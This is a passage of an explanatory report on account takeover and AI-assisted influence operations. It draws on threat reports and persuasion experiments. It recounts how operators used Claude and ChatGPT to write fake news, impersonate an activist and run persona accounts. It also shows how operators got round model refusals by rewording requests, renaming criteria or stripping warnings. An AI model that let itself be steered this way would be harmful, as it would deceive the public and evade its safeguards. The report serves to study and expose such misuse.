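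Adding the totals together would count some crimes twice. If a thief takes over a woman's account and uses it to sell her friend a concert ticket that doesn't exist, the woman may report a hacking, the friend may report a fraud, and the friend's bank may record a payment made under false pretences. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), counts such payments separately. It put reimbursements in 2025 at £354.3 million, or 61% of losses, which implies total losses of about £580 million from scams of every kind, on social media or elsewhere.

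Even an accurate total of reported cases would miss most of the crimes. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

Surveys avoid this problem, and they suggest that social media takeover is far more common. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a charity, surveyed 1,033 members of the public for its *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025). Among those who had been victims of identity crime, 35.3% reported a social media takeover, up from 29.4% a year earlier. Among people who contacted the charity, such takeovers made up only 4.6% of identity misuse cases. People probably seek help when they lose a bank account, but complain to Instagram or open a new account when they lose an Instagram account. The survey is the better guide to how common the crime is, although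 its sample was fairly small and only some of the respondents were victims.

Action Fraud, the predecessor of Britain's Report Fraud service, recorded 22,530 reports of social media and email hacking in 2023 and 35,434 in 2024, according to Greenberg's *Renewed Warnings As Social Media and Email Fraud Skyrockets*. Reported losses from account hacking then rose by 417% in the year to March 2026. But 92% of the reports involving a loss came in the second half of that year, as Report Fraud took over, and the police caution against attributing the whole rise to an increase in crime.

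### Causes that need no AI

The Identity Theft Resource Center traced the original exposure and the later misuse for 395 people. About 280 of them suffered a takeover after one of four kinds of exposure. In almost half of these cases, someone had got into the victim's phone or computer. In about a quarter, a thief had stolen something physical, such as a phone or driving licence. Scams accounted for nearly a fifth and data breaches for about a tenth.

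A persuasive AI-written message would most obviously have helped in the scams. But many people could say only that someone had "hacked" their device, and some of them may have fallen for a phishing message without realising it. The figures also cover all kinds of accounts, most often bank accounts and credit cards.

Sometimes the intruder is someone the victim knows. Among domestic violence survivors who reported a compromise, 53% described unauthorised access to a device, and they could often identify the person responsible. An abuser who has lived with the victim may already have had access.

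Neither credential stuffing, which exploits reused passwords, nor malware that copies logins saved in browsers needs AI. Some of this malware also steals session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. A thief with a valid token may not need the password or the second factor. Signing out of every session normally cancels the tokens. The FBI published an alert about one such malware program, LummaC2, in May 2025.

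Phishing kits are ready-made copies of real login pages that criminals can buy or rent. They made phishing possible for people with little technical skill well before LLMs became available. In April 2025 the FBI released a list of web addresses linked to customers of LabHost, a service that rented out such pages.

The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. It calls the techniques that criminals use on mobile companies "unsophisticated". Only 14 of the complaints mentioned AI, and their combined losses were $13,082.

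Staff who can reset accounts are another weakness, as the 2020 Twitter hijacking showed. Cloned voices might make it easier to deceive them by phone, but an attacker who bribes them doesn't need a cloned voice.

Action Fraud also found a method it calls on-platform chain hacking, in which a thief uses one stolen account to take over others on the same platform. A message from a friend's real account doesn't need to be very well written to convince people, since messages that only forged a friend's name fooled most students in the 2005 Indiana experiment.

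### Why AI's share is hard to measure

In 2025 the FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as related to AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of all losses. The tag means only that the complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who never suspected AI, and it may include someone cheated by a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if people wrote every message. About 6% of investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, compared with 0.4% of phishing complaints.

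The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI involved $632 million, while all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion. It infers that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. The gap could also exist because most of the scams used no AI.

In Britain, the City of London Police counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, about 0.3% of all reported fraud losses. The share in the FBI's figures is about 14 times as high. Differences in how the two agencies collect and label reports are a likelier explanation for much of the gap than greater use of AI against Americans. Britain's new reporting service may also account for part of the rise there.

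Many victims believe that AI played a significant part in the crimes against them, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey, but few are in a position to know. A fluent phishing email may come from an LLM, a capable writer or an old template, and nobody can reliably tell which from the wording alone. Often there is no message to examine. Victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, according to a survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

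Even proof that an attacker used AI would not show that AI caused the takeover, because the attacker might have succeeded anyway. The share due to AI can be written as

S = u × (1 − 1/r)

Here u is the share of takeovers in which attackers used AI, and r is the ratio of the number of takeovers those attackers carried out to the number they would have carried out without it. If attackers used AI in 80% of takeovers but it increased their number of takeovers by only 5%, S would be about 4%. If they used it in only 20% but it doubled their number of takeovers, S would be 10%. The phishing trials suggest that AI may raise r mainly by letting attackers try more targets. Nobody has measured u or r for real takeovers.

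Yearly losses reported to the FTC from scams that began on social media show no obvious jump after LLMs became popular. They rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out that November, and grew by a further 75% over the next three years. This is a rough comparison, because the FTC collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown and losses might have levelled off without AI. Still, the earlier growth shows that social media fraud could spread very fast without LLMs.

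Threat reports don't show how much account takeover is due to AI, because they cover only the users a company caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The count depends partly on how well Anthropic detects misuse, so an increase could mean better detection rather than more attacks. The data also leave out attackers who used no AI, so AI's share can't be calculated from them.

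### Do OpenAI and Anthropic disagree?

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and that its models were not giving them new offensive capabilities. In February 2026, it similarly reported that attackers typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some used several companies' models. OpenAI also described scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign.

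In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It described campaigns run by a state espionage operator, several criminals and an activist who used stolen access to AI services. Each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

Both companies can be right if AI mainly lets people carry out known attacks faster and with less help. A technique that defenders already know is still a new capability for someone who could never use it before. The dates may also matter, because Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, after OpenAI's October statement. Anthropic also says its cases "aren't typical misuse".

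The companies are also largely describing different crimes. Anthropic's claim about skill concerns break-ins at governments and companies. In one case, a criminal linked to the ShinyHunters group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This is close to bulk account takeover, but the tokens belonged to workplace accounts, not social media accounts.

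That kind of attack took real skill, but taking over a Facebook account with a leaked password never took much, so AI has less of a barrier to remove. Rory Innes, who runs the victim support charity The Cyber Helpline, told a London Assembly hearing that criminals need only a phone, an email account and a social media account to do devastating harm, according to the BBC's *Londoners 'disproportionately' affected by fraud*. Another witness said that AI was improving steps within frauds but not yet running them from start to finish.

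Anthropic's conclusion would matter most for social media if AI helped a lone attacker break into a platform or one of its suppliers, since that could expose thousands of accounts at once. There is no published case of this happening to a major social network.

### What thieves do with the accounts

The most common motives for social media hacking that Action Fraud recorded were investment fraud, ticket fraud and theft of the account itself. Both kinds of fraud exploit the trust of the account owner's friends. Tickets are convenient to pretend to sell because buyers are used to paying before they receive them.

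Thieves also use stolen email and mobile phone accounts to get into other accounts. The Identity Theft Resource Center found that mobile phone accounts rose from 3.9% of takeovers in spring 2025 to 6.8% in early 2026, though it cautions that its quarterly figures are estimates.

Spies take over accounts to read the conversations in them. Anthropic reports that a hacking group, which it links to Russian state espionage, targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group linked its own software to victims' accounts through the feature that lets people use WhatsApp on several devices, then copied their conversations in bulk. It also hid the usual signs that someone had read the messages. Users can protect themselves by checking the list of linked devices and removing any they don't recognise. Because the owner can still log in, a takeover like this may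 never appear in crime statistics.

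## How do influence operations use AI to run accounts and produce misinformation?

Influence operations seldom need to steal accounts, because new ones cost almost nothing. Operators use AI to invent the people behind the accounts, write posts, make fake videos and draft progress reports for superiors. Writing and translating are the best-documented uses. Published cases of a model deciding what an account should do next are far rarer.

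An influence operation's posts don't have to be false. According to *Online Influence Campaigns*, true information can also manipulate people, depending on how someone presents it. Meta removes networks of accounts for deceiving people about who runs them, regardless of what they post. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta traces the networks it has removed to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). These counts cover only networks Meta found on its own services.

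### Fake, copied and hijacked accounts

A fake account presents an invented person, while an impersonating account copies a real person's name, picture or voice. An operator can run either without hijacking anyone's account. Most of the published evidence is about fake accounts.

Low prices probably explain much of this. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* that a ready-made fake account cost an average of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 cents on X and 8.6 cents on Facebook in 2025. They also paid €252 for about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which came from 30,011 fake accounts.

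Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026 and mentioned no hijacked accounts in them. It could have missed some, since an AI company sees operators drafting posts but often can't see the accounts that publish them. Hijackers posted pro-Iranian messages from the Obama White House's Instagram account in 2026, but only briefly. An operation that wants an audience for months is better off with an account whose owner won't report it stolen.

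Some operators seem to buy existing accounts and rename them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Facebook page, Kenya Watchtower, that was originally called Farmtown5. It carried posts that a user, probably in Russia, had written with ChatGPT, until Meta removed the page.

Impersonation is rarer and usually targets a specific person. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, claimed that colleagues had made dozens of copies of the dissident Hui Bo's X account so that people searching for him would find them. OpenAI's investigators searched for him and found the copies at the top of the results. They also found five copies on Bluesky, all created on December 5, 2024, which fits the user's claim that the aim there was to take dissidents' names before they joined.

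The People's Mojahedin operation, which scraped hundreds of Iranian channels, also impersonated an activist. Its members had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. Anthropic calls the account a clone but doesn't say whether the operators also had access to his real one. A phone call to the activist would have exposed the fake, but people rarely check when a friend's messages sound like him.

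### Who runs the operations

The actors in Anthropic's nine cases range from lone individuals to governments. Two cases began with outside tips, one from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, and Anthropic found the others itself.

| Audience or target | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Size | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown clients | About 70 fake news sites and more than 320 X accounts | 2 |
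| Malaysian voters | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood, and UN experts critical of the United Arab Emirates | One person, directed by Emirati officials | About 300 social media accounts | 3 |
| Iranians and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
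| Rural Bangladeshis | One person promoting the Awami League party | At least 300 invented news stories | 3 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the People's Mojahedin | The group's own broadcasters, plus Instagram accounts | 2 |
| Kenyan voters | One person, perhaps aligned with the government | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| The Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to the Wagner group's influence branch | A radio station and Telegram channels | 4 |
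| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere | People working with Russian state media | Established state outlets | Not graded |

The last column uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category 1 means content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category 4 means it reached mainstream media. The top of the scale covers policy responses and calls to violence. The scale is a poor guide to audience size. For example, the Bangladeshi operation was rated Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts posting them.

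Several of the operators were selling a service. The French agency's sites took opposing political positions depending on who was paying, and the Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops. When operators work for hire, the client is hard to identify even after investigators have found the supplier. The French network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly favourable to its government, but Anthropic couldn't establish who had commissioned them.

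### Inventing people and institutions

Operators have long given fake accounts stolen photographs, which investigators can trace. OpenAI's February report describes "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His portrait matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

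Many of the French network's commenting accounts used AI-generated portraits, which have no original for anyone to find, and its articles carried the names of invented reporters. Another weakness of the accounts was that most of them dated from the same two months in 2025. A Chinese network also used AI-generated personas to spread pro-Beijing messages in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*.

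An AI-generated face becomes recognisable when operators reuse it. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found the same AI presenter on 154 channels. It appeared so often that social media users turned it into a meme.

Operators can also use personas to pose as members of someone else's audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes operators in China who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer living in America speak about the country's failures. If he had done so, a real person would have been making the operators' argument.

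Another group promoted an invented institution, the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that cast Russia in a favourable light. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that it also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of the institute.

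The company found that none of the articles or country reports on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models. Of a sample of 36 articles, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a migration study under the name of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute's false authority came mostly from plagiarism, and the operation used ChatGPT for advertising. The subtitle of Brandt's article goes further than OpenAI's findings by crediting ChatGPT with helping to build the institute, including its papers and index.

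Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of the findings. Brandt notes that the institute did not address UNICEF's denial of the partnership advertised on its website.

### Writing and translating

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts, known as the fox8 botnet, that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites. They found the botnet because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's refusals, which included phrases such as "as an AI language model".

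Later operations produce far more text and check it somewhat better. The French agency's sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude produced many of them by rewriting real journalism with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The agency was still careless. On September 11, 2025, its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

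One person can now run a similar operation. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program to request fabricated news in Bengali, in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The known total is 1,500 headlines, which implies about 100 batches. The material was for videos and livestreams aimed at rural people with limited literacy, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League was involved.

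AI helps people with an established outlet in different ways. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian-language articles. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings. The results went out through channels that already had audiences. At least one item was broadcast on Russian television or radio, while one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views.

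In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which it turned into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner group created the station in 2017. Listeners would have thought local journalists produced the broadcasts.

Fluent AI translation removes the awkward language that has traditionally hinted at foreign origin, but only from text that the model handles. The Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but the institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so someone had probably run a Slavic text through a translation program.

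Some operators also try to hide their use of AI. In two cases in OpenAI's February report, someone removed the em-dashes from ChatGPT's text before publication, presumably because readers associate them with AI. On one Ghanaian news site, this left a garbled sentence.

The best comparison of AI-written posts comes from a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user in the network had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote both tweets from the same request, the account's audience probably mattered much more than the writing.

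### Joining a real argument

Operators can join an existing controversy instead of inventing one. The Chinese operators who posed as immigrants also used ChatGPT to write comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. They posted these on X next to links to genuine news reports. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

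A second group generated cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its members asked for the drawings to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. X accounts that were probably part of the same network also falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

OpenAI put this activity in Category 1 and found that most posts got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it depends on data centres and was itself a target, so its findings are not good grounds for concluding that opposition to data centres is Chinese propaganda. OpenAI itself calls the debate legitimate and says the operators exploited existing concerns.

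### Faces and voices

The network with the largest measured audience in these cases used the faces of real people. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, describes at least 293 accounts in the network, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between August 7 and November 4, 2026, they posted 3,201 videos that were played 22.1 million times. The network grew from three active accounts posting a combined two videos a day to 157 posting a combined 108 a day.

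Its videos start with footage of a real influencer. AI supplies a new voice and redraws the lips to match a script, which is often also written by AI. In June, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington appears to discuss Canadian job losses, tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The video loops 21 seconds of her original forwards and backwards for 200 seconds.

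The researchers compared the two videos frame by frame, measuring the correlation between pixel values, which is 1 for identical pictures. The median correlation was 0.90 for her hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but 0.61 for her mouth. A genuine second recording would not normally match the first so closely in the hair and eyes, so the figures are strong evidence that someone reused her footage and altered the mouth.

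Another account made six videos in about a week from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one he appears to announce that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Contradictions like this are odd for a campaign with a single political goal, and would make more sense if the operators were testing which message attracts viewers or just wanted attention.

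About 84% of the network's videos concerned Canada, and videos about its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views. The most popular story was a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, with 5.1 million views, or nearly a quarter of the network's total. Researchers confirmed clear falsehoods in the most-watched videos they checked, but this doesn't show how many of the other videos were false.

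The network's TikTok videos had about 18 million plays. Most of its TikTok followers were registered in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467), and few of them would have watched hundreds of times, so TikTok's recommendations probably supplied most of the plays. One person can account for many plays, and some plays may have been fake, because views are easy to buy. Even so, the network's audience was much larger than the known audiences of most operations that OpenAI and Anthropic disrupted.

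The researchers found the network by tracing formats, titles, captions and typing errors that were repeated across accounts. The accounts never disclosed that their videos used AI, and TikTok's own AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage. All the accounts were still active on November 11.

Steel concludes that the operators are almost certainly outside North America. Activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. These clues can't show that a government was involved. The network's purpose is unknown. It had no visible way to make money, unlike the 340 Facebook pages of AI-generated fake news that the same observatory had exposed in June.

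The motive behind the videos that Sadek and Turner studied is also unclear. Besides the recurring AI presenters, they found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of well-known commentators, such as the American television host Rachel Maddow. Much of the commentary was factual, though criticism of the West and praise of China recurred. Sadek and Turner couldn't confirm that the channels belonged to one network, and think some exist to make money. Most of the YouTube videos carried an AI label but still attracted viewers.

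The People's Mojahedin operation created AI-generated avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke Persian. It used them to promote the political programme of the group's leader, Maryam Rajavi, without disclosing that they were artificial.

Meta's reporting on Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, shows that some operators don't try to convince people. By late 2024 the campaign was running large numbers of ads with a little text over an image, without building an audience. Meta's systems block most of these ads before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped for over a month in early 2026, then returned with ads aimed at Hungary's election.

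### Deciding what each account does

In an "influence-as-a-service" operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025, a commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Each account had a persona with its own political views. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, according to the client's aims, and wrote the comments in the appropriate language.

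The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. No post went viral, and Anthropic believes that the operator wanted long-term contact and deliberately promoted moderate opinions. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that a state was involved. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses this case to argue that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that seek virality but poorly for others. A hundred accounts that talked to undecided people over a long period could have an effect without producing a popular post, although there is no evidence that these accounts did.

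The accounts might also be harder to recognise than older bots. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that newer fake accounts join existing conversations with AI-generated text and pictures, whereas older ones relied on high-volume spam.

The 2025 operation is still unusual. In Kenya, the operator chose the topic, message and hashtags, and used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. Most of them praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The People's Mojahedin operation had a shared AI agent that stored banned words and approved sources between sessions, so it could continue without constant direction, but a committee still reviewed the content.

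Customers of the Malaysian platform could choose how many artificial views a target should get, a feature that requires no judgement by a model. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but the seller had an obvious reason to exaggerate these figures. The company, which advertised its product as "military-grade", also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

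### Managing staff and reporting upwards

Influence operations involve a lot of administrative work, which provides some of the most revealing evidence about them. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement mainly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to post negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, accuse her of far-right links, and stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

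OpenAI checked the report against what was online. It found the hashtag the user had named, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, with memes that matched the plan. Few people had seen them; the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

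Other reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and more than 100 tactics. The user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. In another case, operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law.

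Staff have reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors, so the claims that nobody could check deserve some doubt. Their engagement figure is more credible because it is unflattering. Fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, about 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

Managers elsewhere used AI in similar ways. One campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A contractor in Pakistan working on it asked ChatGPT for help following written instructions, which called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. In the Central African Republic, Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, then scored staff articles and advised on whom to dismiss. An Iranian propaganda body used Claude to prepare plans for its ministry, including a nine-part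 portfolio of influence work abroad.

The Emirati operation aimed at an official audience as well as social media. Claude wrote testimony that did not mention the Emirates for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic lists the testimony as delivered, but in its description of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

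### When the models refused

Claude's refusals often changed an operation's wording without stopping it. Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political criteria for scoring staff, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The Malaysian platform's developers negotiated milder wording after Claude recognised one of their dossiers as defamatory.

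Operators can also switch models. The Chinese status reports mention experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that a police unit can run on its own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use. But the user behind the Takaichi plan brought the reports to ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see a programme that had mostly run on other tools.

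## Does AI-made misinformation reach people and change their views?

AI lets operators publish more misinformation, and in experiments AI chatbots change people's minds. But several operations that OpenAI has exposed reached small audiences, and no published study appears to have measured whether an AI-run campaign changed the opinions or votes of the people who saw it.

It is easy to confuse four things: how much an operation produces, how many people see it, whether they believe it, and whether they act on it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that research on AI has mostly measured acceptance. Their argument amounts to this:

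People persuaded = N × r × a

Here N is the number of people an operation tries to reach, r is the share who take in the message, and a is the rise in the share of those people who agree with it. In one of their experiments, a was about 0.13 for both a chatbot and a video. An operation that approached a million people would then gain 1,300 supporters if 1% of them talked to the chatbot, and 26,000 if 20% watched the video. These values of r are invented, but they show how attention can matter more than persuasiveness.

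### More articles, equally persuasive

The clearest evidence on production comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20 the site mostly copied articles from partisan outlets. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included notes from the model, such as a reminder that the article took a cynical tone about the US government.

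After the switch to AI, the site's daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used a busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The range of topics also widened. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets raised agreement with the article's main claim by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible.

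Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. The researchers measured output and persuasiveness but not readership. The site's best-known success was one of about a dozen carefully crafted false stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site carrying such stories look like a real newspaper.

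### What reach figures prove

Threat reports often grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far content spreads, not how many people see it. OpenAI put the campaign for the invented Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three because its content appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. But OpenAI also reported that the institute's typical posts got few views and that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

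The grades also involve some judgement. OpenAI's June report says the Chinese operators' comments about American data centres appeared on several platforms, but grades the activity as confined to one.

The small audiences in these reports may not be typical, because a company may stop some operations before they build an audience. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that misuse of its products achieved little.

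A view count measures how many times a platform displayed something to accounts, not whether people paid attention, whether the views came from different people, or whether anyone was convinced. It also misses people who hear the story from a friend or a politician, as many presumably did with the yachts. Comparing a total with the size of the population also helps. The network of altered influencer videos about Canada got 22 million plays in three months, fewer than one per Canadian.

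The Russian operation around the 2016 US election reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, but that total doesn't show whether it changed their views. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the operation's posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. There could still have been a small effect, and Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a measure of political opinions could miss.

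### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their average rating after the conversation with that of a control group. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10% of people changed sides.

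The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points. A 200-word AI-written message moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% to 52% more.

Personal details added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one. In the phishing trial with 7,700 people, by contrast, they nearly tripled clicks. Personal details can help a phishing email convince the recipient that the sender is genuine, which a political argument doesn't need to do.

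The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. It also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason they persuaded people.

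*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and people were over 18,978 conversations. The models beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

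The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to short replies at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In these experiments, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, but they didn't hurt the persuader.

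Campaign adverts are a more practical comparison than debaters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as adverts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On one immigration policy, the models raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns. In the same study, the instruction to provide facts made GPT models less persuasive.

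### How long do the effects last?

Three of the research teams questioned some of the same people again later.

| Study | Time until follow-up | Share of AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% |

The studies used different models and issues, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve, but the effect faded substantially in all of them. In the longest follow-up, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). By then, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An influence operation that relied on a single conversation would therefore gain little unless the conversation took place shortly before a vote.

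### From belief to action

Changing someone's mind doesn't always change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, the people asked to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

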